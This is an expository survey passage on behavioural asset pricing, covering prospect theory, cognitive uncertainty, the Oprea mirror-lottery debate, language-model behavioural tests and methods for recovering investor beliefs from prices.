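Loss-averse investors require a higher return on a volatile share, and probability weighting makes them accept a lower return on a positively skewed one. The return they require also depends on their past gain or loss on the share, because of the curvature of the value function. Investors with a gain are cautious and require a high return to keep taking the risk, while investors with a loss are willing to gamble and accept a low return.

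This can explain momentum without assuming mistaken beliefs. Most holders of a share that has recently risen have made a gain. Their caution keeps its price too low, so its later return is high. The model also helps explain the low returns of financially distressed firms. Their shares have a small chance of a spectacular recovery, and most holders have lost money. Both properties reduce the return that investors require. The same two properties can outweigh loss aversion in highly volatile shares, which helps explain why these have earned less than less volatile ones. The model also helps explain why profitable firms have high returns and firms that issue new shares have low ones.

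A 2017 test by Huijun Wang and colleagues supports the role of past gains. They divided shares according to whether the average holder had a gain or a loss. More volatile shares earned higher returns among shares with gains, but lower returns among those with losses. A theory in which volatile shares are simply riskier, or simply more exciting, would not predict that reversal.

The model's best-known failures are the high returns on cheap shares and on shares in small firms. Both kinds tend to have positively skewed returns, and cheap shares have often fallen since their holders bought them. These features lower the returns the model predicts. Long-term reversal poses the same difficulty, because most holders of past losers have lost money, which in the model should make later returns low.

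The errors in earnings forecasts discussed earlier explain the returns on cheap shares and small firms better than departures from expected utility do. A preference for gambling after losses raises a share's price, while excessive pessimism about the firm's earnings lowers it, and the pessimism seems to matter more for cheap shares.

### Prices when the odds are unknown

Ambiguity aversion can also raise the equity premium. Suppose an investor would require a premium of 1% on shares if the odds were known. The investor's best estimate of the premium is 4%, but anything from 1% to 7% seems possible. Under the maxmin rule, the investor judges a purchase as if the premium were 1%, so a best estimate of 4% is just enough to make the investor willing to buy. If 4% is correct, an economist who ignores the ambiguity will think that shares pay 3 percentage points too much. The maxmin rule can also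 keep people out of a market, which may help explain why many households own no shares.

Researchers have also used ambiguity aversion to explain why people invest so heavily in their own country. Barberis finds this less convincing than a simple liking for familiar things. American share returns have long and reliable records, so an ambiguity-averse investor in Brazil should prefer American shares, but Brazilians also tend to favour their own market. Barberis adds that economists have developed many mathematical models of ambiguity aversion but have little direct evidence that it affects investors or prices.

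### Reference points, frames and differences between investors

Prospect theory does not specify what investors compare their results with. A return of 3% is a gain compared with zero, but a loss compared with 5% interest or an expected return of 8%. A modeller who can choose the reference point after seeing the data has a good deal of freedom. Barberis, Huang and Santos tested how much the choice mattered. When they lowered the reference return by two percentage points, the premium fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. The remaining premium was still substantial, but about a third of the original depended on an assumption that experiments had not settled.

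The choice of frame is a similar problem. Investors might add up gains and losses over their whole wealth, over all their shares or for each share separately, and the models in this section assume different frames. Benartzi and Thaler could explain the high returns of small firms only by assuming that people judge a small firm's share by itself and compare it with a whole portfolio of large ones. Some results hold under either a broad or a narrow frame. Positively skewed shares are overpriced whether investors think about total wealth or about each share, because in both cases they give extra weight to a small chance of a very large gain. The explanation of momentum is more vulnerable, since it requires investors to count gains and losses separately for each share. Barberis agrees that the field needs a theory of which gains and losses people focus on.

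Most of these models also assume that all investors have the same preferences. Barberis, Huang and Santos argue that their results should hold even if investors' past gains differ, because a rising market gives most investors gains and so makes them less loss averse. This argument is reasonable, but it does not cover investors who would differ in loss aversion even with the same past gains.

Such differences can cause a technical problem. In the model of Barberis and Huang, if an investor multiplies a risky position by $\theta$, its value changes in proportion:

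$$V(\theta R)=\theta^{\alpha}\,V(R)$$

Here $R$ is the return above interest and $\alpha$ is the exponent in the value function. If $V(R)$ is positive, a larger position is always better. A premium just high enough for the average investor to hold shares would therefore lead a less loss-averse investor to borrow without limit, and no price could balance supply and demand. Barberis and Huang suggest ruling out positions that could leave an investor with negative wealth, or adding ordinary utility from consumption, which gives investors a reason to limit their positions. These remedies restore an equilibrium but do not show that the premium stays high. If loss-tolerant people own most shares, as the surveys in the previous section suggest, the premium could be much smaller than these models predict.

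Institutions also own much of the stock market, and they do not feel losses as individuals do. Benartzi and Thaler reply that pension fund managers must report results every year and do not expect to keep their jobs for as long as the fund will exist. Many universities spend a fixed percentage of their endowment's average value over the last few years, so a fall in share prices forces them to cut their budgets. Both arrangements lead to frequent evaluation and a special dislike of losses. They also weaken the link to the experiments, because a fund manager's fear of reporting a loss depends on the terms of the job.

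## The case that both failures come from limited mental processing

Every model so far explains investors' behaviour through either what they believe or how they choose. In recent years some economists have argued that many misjudgements of evidence and many departures from expected utility have the same cause. They argue that revising a belief and valuing a gamble are both hard, so few people work out either exactly, and their answers end up too close to some intermediate value. Barberis calls this shift of interest "the cognitive turn".

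### Answers pulled towards a default

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, start from a person's own doubt about which belief or decision is right, which they call cognitive uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about whether a share will rise. Someone can know exactly what the evidence is and still doubt whether they have reasoned from it properly. Traditional models omit this doubt, as do most behavioural models, in which investors make errors with complete confidence.

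Let $a^*$ be the answer a perfect reasoner with the same information and tastes would give, and let $d$ be the default, the answer the person would give without thinking. Thinking produces only a rough idea of $a^*$, so the person compromises between the two. On average the answer is

$$E[a]=\lambda\,a^*+(1-\lambda)\,d.$$

The weight $\lambda$ (here unrelated to loss aversion) is closer to 1 when the person's thinking is more accurate. In a version that Barberis sets out, the person's first guess about $a^*$ and the error in their thinking are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma^2$ respectively, and $\lambda=\sigma_0^2/(\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2)$. Investors in the overconfidence model used the same formula to weigh a noisy signal about a share, but here the noisy signal comes from the person's own reasoning.

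In the urn experiment with twelve chips, the correct answer is 0.97, and with two urns the natural default is 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.53, the average answer is 0.53 × 0.97 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 0.75, in the middle of the range that people give. A 5% chance of winning $100 is worth $5 to someone indifferent to risk. If the default is $50 and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the average answer is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = $9.50, close to the $10 that prospect theory's formula gives. The same equation therefore produces both conservatism and probability weighting.

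The theory fits the urn and the lottery ticket with different weights, however. At the urn's weight of 0.53, the ticket would be worth about $26, far more than people say it is. A modeller who can pick a new weight for every problem can match almost any answer, so the theory needs a separate measure of how unsure people are.

Enke and Graeber measured cognitive uncertainty by asking people how certain they were of their own answers. In a 2022 experiment, 500 people recruited online named the sure amount they thought was as good as a lottery, such as a 10% chance of $20. They then stated how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them lay within 50 cents of that amount. Another 500 people saw balls drawn from one of two bags, estimated the probability that it was each bag, and stated how certain they were that the best possible estimate lay within one percentage point of theirs.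 Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus the stated certainty, and it was above zero for 83% of the lottery valuations and 93% of the beliefs.

The more uncertain people were, the less their answers changed with the facts. A perfect reasoner who was indifferent to risk would score 1 in every row of the table.

| | No cognitive uncertainty | Cognitive uncertainty of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Response of a lottery's value to the chance of winning | 0.73 | 0.40 |
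| Response of a belief to the correct probability | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the prior odds | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the likelihood ratio | 0.37 | 0.27 |

In the first column, people who reported no doubt still responded too little on average, which is a problem for the theory. But the median lottery valuation in this group showed almost no probability weighting, so large errors by a minority probably account for much of this shortfall.

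Careless people might both doubt their answers and answer badly, which would produce the same correlation. Enke and Graeber therefore made the problems harder for a random half of participants by writing the probabilities as arithmetic expressions, so that a 10% chance became (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 45% for lotteries and 48% for beliefs, and both kinds of answer moved closer to the middle. This is direct evidence that some probability weighting comes from difficulty processing the odds.

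They also offer a reason why people respond less to several signals than to one of the same total strength. Two blue balls and a red one support the mostly blue bag exactly as strongly as a single blue ball, but people feel less certain after seeing the three. This may be why $\lambda$ has to be so low to fit people's answers in the twelve-chip example.

The default is harder to pin down. Enke and Graeber estimate it at about 52% for beliefs and 40 to 43% of the prize for lotteries. The lower figure for lotteries helps explain an asymmetry in the 1992 prospect theory data, where students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. The first answer is $9 above the expected value and the second is $17 below it. A default of $50 would make the two errors equal, whereas a default of $36 and a $\lambda$ of 0.71 produce both answers. But the theory does not explain why the default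 is $36. Enke and Graeber increased the number of possible outcomes from two to ten, which might be expected to lower the default, but the results were mixed.

If a single limitation caused both failures, people who are unsure about lotteries should also be unsure about their beliefs. The correlation between a person's uncertainty about lotteries and about a forecast of the American stock market was only 0.19. It was 0.35 between the bag problems and the forecast, which both concern beliefs. These figures are probably too low, since each person answered only one question about the stock market. Even so, the experiments' evidence that the same people get both wrong is weaker than their evidence that hard problems distort beliefs and choices in the same way.

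### Imprecise perception of amounts and odds

People in the card experiments described earlier started at 0.5 and overreacted to weak signals, which a pull towards 0.5 cannot explain. Models of noisy coding can accommodate this because they place the imprecision earlier, when a person takes in the amounts, the odds or the strength of the news. The idea comes from research on perception, in which people judging a length or a brightness lean towards the values they are used to.

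Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford published a model of this kind for risky choices in 2021. Suppose that a person perceives an amount $X$, on average, as

$$\hat X = M^{1-\beta}X^{\beta},$$

where $M$ is a typical amount and $\beta$ is 0.8. The person can have $10 for certain or an even chance of $22. The larger amount is 2.2 times the smaller, but the person perceives it as only 2.2^0.8 = 1.88 times as large. An even chance is worth taking only if the prize looks at least twice as large as the sure amount, so the person takes the $10, although the gamble is worth $11 on average. An observer would call this risk aversion. But the person is indifferent to risk and only perceives large amounts as less different from small ones than they are.

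Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin added in 2022 that people perceive amounts most precisely in the range they encounter most often, much as the eye adapts to the light in a room. A person's apparent taste for risk can therefore change after a run of unusually large or small payoffs.

The stage at which noise enters also matters for share prices. Barberis suggests that cognitive uncertainty explains post-earnings-announcement drift, since investors who are unsure what the news implies stay close to their old valuation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the earnings experiment described earlier responded more strongly to the smallest surprises when the task was harder. Their response fits better with investors misperceiving how much the news matters.

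### Remembered returns

Memory also limits beliefs. A person forecasting next year's return may recall some past years and imagine that the future will be like them, so the forecast depends on which years come to mind. Barberis describes a large 2024 survey by Jiang, Liu, Peng and Yan that asked Chinese investors which market episodes they remembered. The investors mostly recalled recent or dramatic episodes. They were also more likely to recall earlier good returns after a good return, and earlier bad returns after a bad one.

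This last tendency alone can produce extrapolation. Suppose shares gained 20% in half of all past years and lost 10% in the other half, for an average of 5%. Suppose also that after a good year, three-quarters of the years an investor recalls are good ones. The investor then forecasts a return of 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10 = 12.5%. After a bad year the proportions are reversed, and the forecast is −2.5%. The investor averages the recalled years correctly but does not adjust for recalling too many years like the most recent one.

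In the fading-memory and lifetime-experience models described earlier, the weight on a past return depends only on its date. The survey suggests that they are incomplete, because an old crash can outweigh a recent quiet year. It also suggests why investors might overreact to dramatic news, which reminds them of other dramatic events. However, the survey does not bear directly on preferences, and could not explain why someone who knows the odds overpays for a lottery ticket.

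### Learning from rewards without beliefs

Reinforcement learning is learning to repeat actions that have paid and avoid those that have not. Barberis says neuroscientists have strong evidence that the brain learns in this way, and in 2023 he and Jin applied the idea to an investor dividing money between assets. For each action $a$ in each situation $s$, the investor keeps a number $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the investor updates the number:

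$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_t(s_{t+1},a')-Q_t(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. The term in square brackets is positive if the outcome was better than the investor's number implied and negative if it was worse.

For a simple case, set $\gamma$ to zero and $\alpha$ to 0.3, and suppose there is only one situation. An investor values holding shares at 5 and holding cash at 2, and so holds shares. The shares lose 15. Their value to the investor falls to 5 + 0.3 × (−15 − 5) = −1, and the investor moves to cash. The next year, shares gain 30. The investor earned 2 from cash, as expected, so neither number changes and the investor stays out of the market. (Practical versions make the learner try other actions occasionally, to avoid getting stuck like this.)

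An investor with beliefs about returns would have learned from that gain of 30 without owning any shares, but this investor has no such beliefs. The equation contains only a value for each action, with no probability of any return and no model of how the market works. A person who learned in this way alone could manage money for decades and still be unable to say how likely shares are to fall by a fifth next year. Such a person makes no belief error, because they have no belief that could be wrong. They don't fit the usual account of non-standard preferences either, because it describes how people choose given their beliefs.

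Barberis and Jin find that the framework helps explain why investors rely so much on returns they have personally experienced and why their holdings respond so little to the beliefs they state.

### Prospect theory without risk

If people choose oddly between gambles because gambles are hard to value, they should still choose oddly when the risk is removed but the difficulty remains. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. A lottery on this set paid the contents of one randomly chosen box, while a "mirror" paid the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 can only cost people money, whatever they feel about risk.

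Other mirrors tested loss aversion. If half the boxes hold a loss of $10 and half a gain of $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain, so someone who chooses $0 instead can't be avoiding a loss.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued both lotteries and mirrors. The four tendencies that probability weighting explains, such as overvaluing an unlikely gain, were 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one task also tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came purely from a taste about risk, people would show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, but only 14% of participants did so.

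Arithmetic does not seem to be the obstacle, because replacing the 100 boxes with four made little difference. Changing how valuations were elicited affected them about four times as much as removing the risk did. In a version with university students and stakes five times as high, the four tendencies were 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, blame a confusing design for these results. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value the two alike. These participants also chose plainly inferior options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the quarter who answered every comprehension question correctly, median valuations of mirrors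 were correct or nearly so, but median valuations of lotteries still showed the usual patterns.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train people, who received corrections and made fewer errors as they went on. He also shows that the result depends on using the median. Even among people who made no training errors, the average valuation of every mirror in the main tests was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three-quarters of individual errors went in that direction. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained strong in this group.

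The two sides describe different parts of the same data. The median careful participant valued mirrors correctly, while a substantial minority made errors, mostly in one direction. The direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the correct value is $2.50 and the possible answers run from $0 to $25, even random answers will mostly be too high. Answering at random is still a failure of processing, and Enke and Graeber accept occasional random choice as one interpretation of their formula, but it need not involve any particular way of thinking about gambles.

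Oprea's experiment supports the claim that some apparent probability weighting and loss aversion is error. Risk itself may still matter, though, because the people who best understood the task treated risky and riskless boxes differently.

The dispute also concerns what prospect theory is. The blog Data Colada reported Oprea as claiming that prospect theory explains the patterns incorrectly. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea objects that he did not reject the theory, which has always described how people choose, and that his evidence concerns what it describes. Finding the same patterns in mirrors is indeed no reason to doubt that they occur in real gambles. A market model that uses prospect theory to predict prices could stay the same even if every departure from expected utility turned out to be a mistake.

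### New reasons for old assumptions

This is also one of Barberis's worries about the approach. Economists already knew that probability weighting implies low returns on shares that resemble lottery tickets. If cognitive uncertainty causes the weighting, they have a better reason to assume it, but the prediction is the same. He would prefer new predictions or applications, and notes that low-level psychology is harder to connect to markets than prospect theory or overconfidence. The experiments do suggest one possible new prediction, which is that if weighting increases with difficulty, lottery-like shares should be most overpriced when their odds are hardest to work out. A fixed weighting function does not imply this.

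He also worries about discipline in modelling. Until recently the field relied mainly on over-extrapolation, overconfidence and prospect theory. Modellers can now also choose from noise, memory, attention, complexity and learning from rewards, which can have opposite effects. A pull towards a default makes people react too little, while recalling similar episodes makes them react too much. An economist who can pick either after seeing the data can explain any result, a complaint Fama made about behavioural finance in 1998. The remedy is to measure the mechanism separately, as Enke and Graeber did with uncertainty and the Chinese survey did with memory.

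### Evidence from language models

Finance researchers have also put the classic questions to large language models (AI systems that produce text), which vary in size and ability. If limited processing capacity caused both failures, the more capable models should make fewer errors of both kinds.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. The more capable models did better on questions about beliefs. Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On questions about preferences, however, the more capable models gave more human answers, which violate expected utility. Anthropic's older Claude 2 answered one of six as most people do, the small Claude 3 Haiku answered three, and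 the large Claude 3 Opus answered four.

Two tasks closer to finance gave similar results. Large models judged the persistence of a random series more accurately than small ones did. But when choosing how much to invest in a share, large models were influenced more than small ones by the visually striking parts of its price chart. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility modestly reduced both kinds of error.

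In these models, greater capability did not remove the two failures together. That is evidence against a common cause in language models, but only weak evidence about people. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings of their answers made the larger models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved their grasp of statistics. A model can copy a popular choice even when it is able to solve the problem. Its training data may also have included the correct answers to famous belief questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also old models that developers have replaced several times.

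Two trading experiments from April 2026 include some newer models, though neither repeats the comparison between belief and preference questions. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that AI traders expected recent returns to continue and were more willing to sell shares that had gained, even after allowing for their own forecasts. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models forecast the price of an asset in a simulated market. When all the traders in a market used the same model, five models produced bubbles, while three, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, kept the price at or very near its fundamental value. One of the five, Qwen3-14B, produced bubbles only when its step-by-step reasoning was on, so more processing made its errors worse.

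## Whether prices and choices can separate beliefs from preferences

An investor's refusal to buy a share, like the price at which it trades, depends on both what people believe and what they want. Economists can separate beliefs from preferences only with a theory of how choices reveal beliefs or a restriction on how preferences can affect prices. They have both, but each works only under conditions that many behavioural investors violate.

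### How Savage derives probabilities from choices

Savage's theory derives a person's beliefs from their choices. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if a certain football team wins. The prize is the same, so if they choose the bet on rain, they must think rain is more likely. Enough choices of this kind rank all events by likelihood. To turn the ranking into numbers, Savage needed infinitely many possible states of the world. He proved that when a person's choices obey all his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler way to get numbers by adding lottery tickets with known odds. If a person is indifferent between $100 if it rains and a ticket with a 30% chance of $100, their probability of rain is 0.3.

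In Savage's theory, a belief is a pattern in what someone would choose. Schweighofer-Kodritsch notes that a person who is indifferent between all the available acts has no defined probabilities. A person whose choices violate the axioms also has no beliefs in Savage's sense, whatever they might answer if asked. This is awkward for behavioural finance, because researchers must identify a person's beliefs before they can say that the person chooses oddly given those beliefs.

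### Beliefs without expected utility

Mark Machina and David Schmeidler removed much of this difficulty in 1992 with the idea of probabilistic sophistication. A probabilistically sophisticated person assigns a probability $p(s)$ to each state and cares about an act $f$ only through the chances it gives of each outcome $x$:

$$V(f)=W(P_f),\qquad P_f(x)=\sum_{s:\,f(s)=x}p(s)$$

In SEU, $W$ is expected utility. $W$ could instead apply the decision weights of prospect theory, and the person's choices would still reveal a single set of probabilities.

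The two buyers described earlier would each pay 3 for a share with a 1% chance of paying 100. One knows the odds but overweights them, and the other believes the chance is 3%. Although they would pay the same price, an observer can tell them apart by offering to exchange the share for a lottery ticket that also pays 100, with known odds. The first buyer will accept a ticket with a 1% chance, because he overweights the odds of the ticket and the share equally. The second will insist on a ticket with a 3% chance.

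This method fails for people who are averse to ambiguity. Someone facing Ellsberg's urn with unknown proportions might exchange a bet on either colour for a ticket with a 40% chance of winning. The two 40% figures cannot be the person's probabilities for the two colours, because they add up to only 80%. The odds on real shares are also unknown, so an investor who dislikes unknown odds will look like a pessimist in such an exchange.

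It also fails when money matters more in some states than in others. A stockbroker who would lose her job in a crash may prefer $100 if shares crash to $100 if a coin lands heads, even if she thinks a crash is much less likely than heads. Aumann put this problem to Savage, who acknowledged it in a letter. One can sometimes avoid the problem by treating "$100 and a job" and "$100 and no job" as different outcomes, but then people must judge bizarre combinations, such as being hanged "without damage to my health or reputation", which Savage joked he would not mind. According to Schweighofer-Kodritsch, no scheme of payments can reliably elicit people's true beliefs about an event in which they have a stake.

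Ordinary portfolio choices can be uninformative about beliefs even without these complications. *The identification of beliefs from asset demand* (Kubler and Polemarchakis, 2015) considers an observer who knows how much an investor would buy at every nearby combination of prices and wealth. If the investor follows expected utility and can also buy a safe asset, the observer can work out the investor's beliefs under fairly mild conditions. But an investor with logarithmic utility, no future income and only one risky asset to buy will put a fraction $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of their wealth into it, whatever they believe about it, where $\beta$ is their discount factor. With $\beta$ at 0.95 and wealth of 1,000, an optimist and a pessimist both invest 487. Optimism makes the asset more attractive, but it also makes the investor expect to be richer and so have less need to save, and the two effects cancel.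 The result that beliefs can be recovered also assumes expected utility, so it cannot be used to test that assumption.

### Why the case for Bayes' rule depends on expected utility

In theory, dynamic consistency also connects the two assumptions about rational investors. It means that a person who plans how to respond to some piece of news still wants to follow that plan when the news arrives.

Let $F$ be the news, and take two plans, $f$ and $g$, that lead to the same outcomes unless $F$ occurs. Before the news, an SEU agent prefers $f$ if

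$$\sum_{s\in F}p(s)\,[u(f(s))-u(g(s))]>0.$$

States outside $F$ drop out, as the sure-thing principle requires. Dividing the sum by $p(F)$ keeps its sign and turns each $p(s)$ into $p(s)/p(F)$, the probability given by Bayes' rule after $F$. If the person's preferences after the news agree with their earlier preferences for every such pair of plans, their new probabilities must be the Bayesian ones. Given SEU, dynamic consistency and Bayes' rule are therefore essentially equivalent. An investor who plans to buy the share from the first section if the news is good, but keeps their probability at 0.5 when good news arrives, will abandon the plan although nothing unforeseen has happened.

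The argument breaks down for a person who makes the Allais choices. Such a person prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, but prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. Suppose the gamble has two stages, with a 25% chance of reaching the second, and the person plans by looking at the overall odds. They plan to try for the 4,000. On reaching the second stage, they correctly revise its probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and then change their mind and take the 3,000. (People who choose the 3,000 in advance, as most did in the two-stage experiment described earlier, avoid this change of mind.)

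An observer who assumed expected utility would blame the switch on faulty updating. Under that theory, someone who originally planned to take an 80% chance of 4,000 over a certain 3,000 must prefer it, so if they switch, they must now think the chance is below 80%. A departure from expected utility can therefore look exactly like a belief error. Such a departure also weakens the normative case for Bayes' rule, because a person who updates by Bayes' rule and judges each gamble by its overall odds will carry out all their plans only if they also obey independence. A modeller who combines Bayes' rule with prospect theory should expect investors to abandon their own plans sometimes.

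### Price as probability times discount factor

Market prices raise the stockbroker's problem on a much larger scale. Under very general conditions, the price of an asset that pays $x(s)$ in state $s$ is

$$P=\sum_s p(s)\,m(s)\,x(s).$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that investors assign to state $s$, and $m(s)$ is the stochastic discount factor, the value they place today on one unit of money in that state, per unit of probability. The discount factor is high in states where money is scarce, such as a recession. An asset that pays 1 only in state $s$ costs $p(s)m(s)$, so we can infer the product from prices, but not $p(s)$ and $m(s)$ separately.

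Suppose good news has come out about the firm in the first section, whose share will end at 120 or 76, and the price has stayed at 98. Ignore interest. At least two accounts fit:

| | Believed probability that the firm is good | Value of money if good | Value of money if bad | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors ignored the news | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Investors updated correctly | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 98 |

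Any other asset whose payment depends on the firm, such as an option on its shares, also has the same price under both accounts, so collecting more prices does not help distinguish them. In general, every price stays the same if one multiplies the probability of each state $s$ by a positive number $h(s)$, chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1, and divides the discount factor for that state by the same number.

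The second account requires money to be worth 2.3 times as much if the firm is bad. That is hard to believe for a small firm in a diversified portfolio, because its failure would barely affect what its owners can spend. It is much more plausible for the market as a whole, because crashes often come with recessions. But a loss-averse investor may care about losses on a single share even if they barely affect her spending. Someone who correctly believes the 0.7, judges the share by itself and counts losses 2.25 times would pay at most 98.4, almost the same as someone who ignored the news.

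Dividing each product $p(s)m(s)$ by their sum gives numbers that add up to 1, which economists call risk-neutral probabilities. These are the beliefs that would explain the prices if investors did not care about risk. In the example, the risk-neutral probability that the firm is good is 0.5 in both accounts. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued in 2012 that policymakers should base their outlook on risk-neutral probabilities. But because these probabilities mix beliefs with preferences, they cannot show whether investors made a mistake.

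### Recovering beliefs from prices

In 2015 Stephen Ross seemed to have found a way to separate the two parts. Suppose the economy moves between $n$ states, and $q_{ij}$ is today's price, in state $i$, of 1 unit of money next year in state $j$. With two states there are four such prices but six unknowns, namely two free probabilities and four discount factors. Ross cut the number of unknowns by assuming that the discount factors have the form

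$$m_{ij}=\delta\,\frac{g_j}{g_i},$$

where $g_i$ measures how much investors value money in state $i$. Only $\delta$ and the ratio of the two $g$'s are then unknown, so the four prices determine everything. Mathematically, the table of prices has just one eigenvector with all positive entries, and the probabilities follow from it.

Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2015) proved in *Misspecified Recovery* that Ross's method finds investors' true beliefs only if the discount factor has no permanent component (in their terms, a trivial martingale component). Ross's formula implies that whenever the economy returns to an earlier state, money regains its earlier value, apart from steady discounting. This is false if some shocks never fade, and the method then attributes their effect to beliefs.

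A simple economy shows how large the error can be. Each year consumption rises by 4% or falls by 2%, with equal probability and regardless of the past. Investors know this and have a relative risk aversion of 10. Money is therefore worth 1.81 times as much to them after a bad year as after a good one, since (1.04/0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 1.81. Because each change in consumption is permanent, Ross's method returns the risk-neutral probabilities, and puts the chance of a bad year at 0.64 instead of the true 0.5. An analyst would conclude that investors are pessimistic, although their beliefs are correct and the difference comes from their risk aversion.

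If consumption instead fluctuated around a fixed trend, the method would give the right answer for these investors. Borovička and colleagues show that it can still fail for investors who also care directly about news of the distant future, as in long-run risk models. In a standard version of such a model, the recovered probabilities implied lower and more volatile growth than the true ones, and were very close to the risk-neutral probabilities. This was an illustration rather than a measurement, but most economists think some economic shocks are permanent, so the condition for successful recovery looks implausible.

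A more modest aim is to find the range of beliefs consistent with asset prices. In *Robust identification of investor beliefs*, Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2020) assume a model of the discount factor and use a limited set of asset returns. Many beliefs usually fit, so the paper keeps only those whose statistical divergence from rational expectations is below a chosen limit. One common measure of divergence is relative entropy, $\sum_s \tilde p(s)\ln[\tilde p(s)/p(s)]$, where $p(s)$ is the true probability of state $s$ and $\tilde p(s)$ is the investor's.

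For example, suppose a share will end at 120, 98 or 76, each with a true probability of one third. Its price is 98, and the economist assumes that investors are indifferent to risk. The price shows only that investors expect 98 on average. They might be certain of 98, or they might think 98 impossible and the other two outcomes equally likely. But if the economist limits the relative entropy of their beliefs with respect to the true probabilities to 0.044, they must put the probability of 120 between about 0.26 and 0.40.

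The economist chooses the limit, and a looser limit gives a wider range. Even so, setting a limit seems more honest than assuming that beliefs are exactly right or follow one particular bias. Chen and colleagues can also narrow the range by requiring beliefs to match survey answers. However, the range does not isolate beliefs, because, as they point out, ambiguity aversion or a permanent component missing from the model of the discount factor could produce the same apparent distortion.

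### How much a rational belief should move

A series of prices can help separate beliefs from the value of money in a way that a single price cannot, because beliefs should change with news while the relative value of money in two future states may stay much the same for a few months. The test based on this difference starts from the rule about movement and uncertainty that Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler applied to betting and option prices.

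Let $\pi_t$ be a rational person's probability at time $t$ that some event will happen. Nobody can predict the direction in which a rational belief will change, so the average of $\pi_{t+1}$, given what the person knows at time $t$, is $\pi_t$. It follows that

$$E[(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2]=E[\pi_{t+1}^2]-E[\pi_t^2].$$

Adding this up over all periods, the terms in the middle cancel. By the final date $T$ the person knows the answer, so $\pi_T$ is 0 or 1 and equals its own square. Its average is $\pi_0$. Therefore

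$$E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2=E[\pi_T^2]-\pi_0^2=\pi_0(1-\pi_0).$$

The expected sum of squared changes equals the initial uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. Suppose the event is that two coin tosses both give heads. The belief starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0 and total movement is 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, so total movement is 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

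### Extending the rule to option prices

Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, extended the rule to risk-neutral probabilities. If money is worth $\phi$ times as much in the state in question as in the alternative, the risk-neutral odds are $\phi$ times the believed odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*_t}{1-\pi^*_t}=\phi\,\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}$$

Suppose an option that pays $1 in one state keeps swinging in price between $0.90 and $0.10, while an option on the other state does the reverse. The $0.90 price could mean that investors think the states equally likely but value money nine times more in the first state ($\phi = 9$). If $\phi$ stays at 9, a price of $0.10 means that the believed odds of the first state have fallen to 1 to 81, a probability of about 0.01. Each swing between 0.5 and 0.01 has a squared change of about 0.24. The squared changes in a rational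 belief that starts at 0.5 should add up to only 0.25 on average, so repeated swings should be rare, however much investors dislike risk.

Smaller amounts of excess movement can be innocent. If $\phi$ is 3 in the coin example, the risk-neutral probability of two heads starts at 0.5. Its expected movement is 0.3125, more than the initial uncertainty of 0.25, although beliefs are perfectly rational. Augenblick and Lazarus therefore worked out how much excess movement risk aversion can explain:

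$$E[\text{movement}^*]-\pi^*_0(1-\pi^*_0)\;\le\;(\pi^*_0-\pi_0)\,\pi^*_0\;\le\;(\pi^*_0)^2$$

In the coin example, the first limit is 0.125 and the actual excess is 0.0625. The second limit holds for any $\phi$ of at least 1. For example, if the risk-neutral probability starts at 0.2, excess movement cannot average more than 0.04.

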